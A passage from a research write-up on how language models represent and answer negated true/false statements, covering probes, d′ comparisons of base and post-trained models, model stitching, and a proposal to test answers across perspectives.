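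ALiT clearly changes how the model answers, but we don't know whether it also changes how the model represents truth. The training adjusted attention and MLP calculations throughout the model, which could alter its internal states, but the researchers did not probe those states afterwards or ask the trained model whether negated statements were true. They also tested ALiT on only one model.

### Ordinary post-training

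Most assistants get no special training on negation, so any improvement has to come from ordinary post-training. To test for improvement, Laubrock compared six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions on 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark. In one pair, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false.

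Each model had to say whether a statement was true or false. Laubrock measured how much more probable "True" was than "False", and checked whether this preference was stronger for true statements than for false ones. The measure was d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which comes from research on human perception:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here the AUROC compares the model's preferences for "True" instead of a probe's scores. The function z converts the AUROC into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model can't separate the two kinds of statement, and a negative d′ means it tends to rank them in reverse. With 748 pairs, the highest possible d′ is 4.54.

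| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | not available | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | not available | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not available | 4.54 |

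Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in all six base models, and also in the final models, with a lowest d′ of 4.31. Several base models' answers separated them much less well. OLMo 2's d′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and Apertus's −0.88 to about 0.27. The results for the Gemma base models are less certain because these models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of less than a third.

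The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to nearly everything, so counting correct answers would have put both at about 50% and hidden the difference between them. A general preference for "False" can't explain Apertus's negative d′, because it would affect true and false statements equally. Something about the false statements made "True" a more likely answer to them than to the true statements.

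Laubrock trained a second probe on affirmative statements about cities and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models it ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus, so it was probably detecting whether the city and the country belong together. The models' answers may have followed the same association, but Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus.

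This reversal means that post-training changed the model's internal states as well as its answers. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, the general truth direction became stronger relative to the polarity-dependent one. But both probes read the states at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so the reversal alone doesn't show that the model represented the statement itself differently.

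### Where the improvement lies

To locate the change, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another, a method called model stitching. OLMo 2 and Apertus both have 32 layers. The table shows d′ on 300 of the pairs for hybrids with base layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers above. The maximum d′ for these pairs is 4.15.

| Layers from the base model | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
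|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| First 8 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| First 12 | not reported | 1.33 |
| First 16 | 0.38 | −0.94 |

The improvement therefore depends mainly on layers 9 to 16. Other researchers found that at about the same depth in Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, the truth direction stabilizes and attention matters most for "not".

Laubrock then copied internal states from the fine-tuned model into the base model, for only some of the tokens at a time. By the middle of the network, copying the states of just the tokens after the statement (the instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:") produced the whole improvement. In earlier layers, OLMo 2 and Apertus differed. Copying only the states of the statement's own tokens produced 82% of the improvement at layer 12 in OLMo 2, but never more than 23% in Apertus.

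In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning gave the negated statement a different representation, which the base model's upper layers could already use correctly. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the new representation did not depend on an earlier request to judge the statement. In Apertus, most of the change was in how the model used the statement to form an answer. The two Gemma models showed a mixture of these changes. Copying the internal states for the statement produced at most 45% of the improvement in the 12-billion-parameter version and 19% in the smaller one.

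### Different examples, similar loss

Supervised fine-tuning is closer to plain prediction than the other training methods discussed here, because it normally keeps the next-token loss and applies it to the assistant's replies in example dialogues. The main difference from plain prediction is the training text. If the user in an example asks whether a statement is true and the assistant answers correctly, then predicting the answer depends on whether the statement is true.

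Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false among the 939,344 dialogues in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. Apertus's data contained an estimated 2,300. Many of the Apertus examples were mathematical statements with written-out reasoning, often with negations. These examples may have caused the improvement, but training on reasoning or on reading questions carefully could also have helped.

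A small number of examples can have such an effect, as another experiment showed for a different judgment. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary dialogues, with or without about 2,000 correct judgments of whether a German news article was written by a person or an AI. On new articles, the model's d′ (where 0 is chance) was −0.30 without the extra judgments and 4.28 with them. Probes could separate the two kinds of text even before the model was trained on these judgments. But the extra training also made the model do worse than chance on short chat messages, with a d′ of −0.58, because the features that distinguished AI-written news indicated the opposite in chats. Examples can therefore teach a model to use information it already represents, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of text.

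Two results limit how much can be attributed to post-training. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already ranked the negated statements perfectly, possibly because their original training text included instructions and answers. Post-training also made little difference when the model lacked knowledge. On affirmative statements about a wide range of facts, the d′ of OLMo 2's answers rose only from 1.79 to 1.84. A probe of the base model's internal states reached only 2.15, so those states contained little information beyond what the answers already reflected.

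### Testing an answer in different settings

Lopez-Paz's proposal leaves the training objective behind. If likelihood is a poor guide to truth, a model could instead check, when it answers, whether its answer stays the same as the setting changes. Lopez-Paz sketches the procedure in five steps:

1. The model receives a question.
2. It lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that could affect the answer.
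3. It answers the question separately from each perspective.
4. It reads all the answers and extracts what they have in common.
5. Optionally, developers train the model on the common answer.

Given a patient's symptoms, the model could answer from the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Self-consistency, an existing method, takes a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question. Lopez-Paz's version changes the context each time and compares the reasoning as well as the answers. The common answer could even be unlikely from every single perspective.

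The paper reports no experiment with this procedure. An earlier method, invariant risk minimization, tried to apply the same principle during training by finding features that support the same prediction rule in every setting. For photographs of cows and camels, that should mean using the animal's shape instead of the background. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there was limited evidence that the method outperformed ordinary training, but suggests that language models may do better because their written reasoning provides more information than a single label. That advantage depends on the written reasoning matching how the model reached its answer.

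Lopez-Paz also points out that the perspectives of a single model are not independent sources. If all the training text about broken mirrors is wrong, changing the perspective may not reveal the error. Catching it would require other models, a document search or an experiment. Requiring agreement across too many perspectives could also make the answer too general to be informative.

Negation adds a difficulty that the paper doesn't discuss. Changing the wording would expose many errors, since Gemma 3 12B often repeated an answer with one form of negation and changed it with another. But "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers. The correct replies might be "Paris", "Lisbon" and "Rome", and every wrong reply would be "Madrid", so a search for the most stable answer could pick "Madrid". The procedure is better suited to asking whether "Madrid is not the capital of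 Spain" is true, because the correct answer is the same in every setting.

Without the optional training step, the procedure leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it could change the final answer but not what the model has learned about "not".
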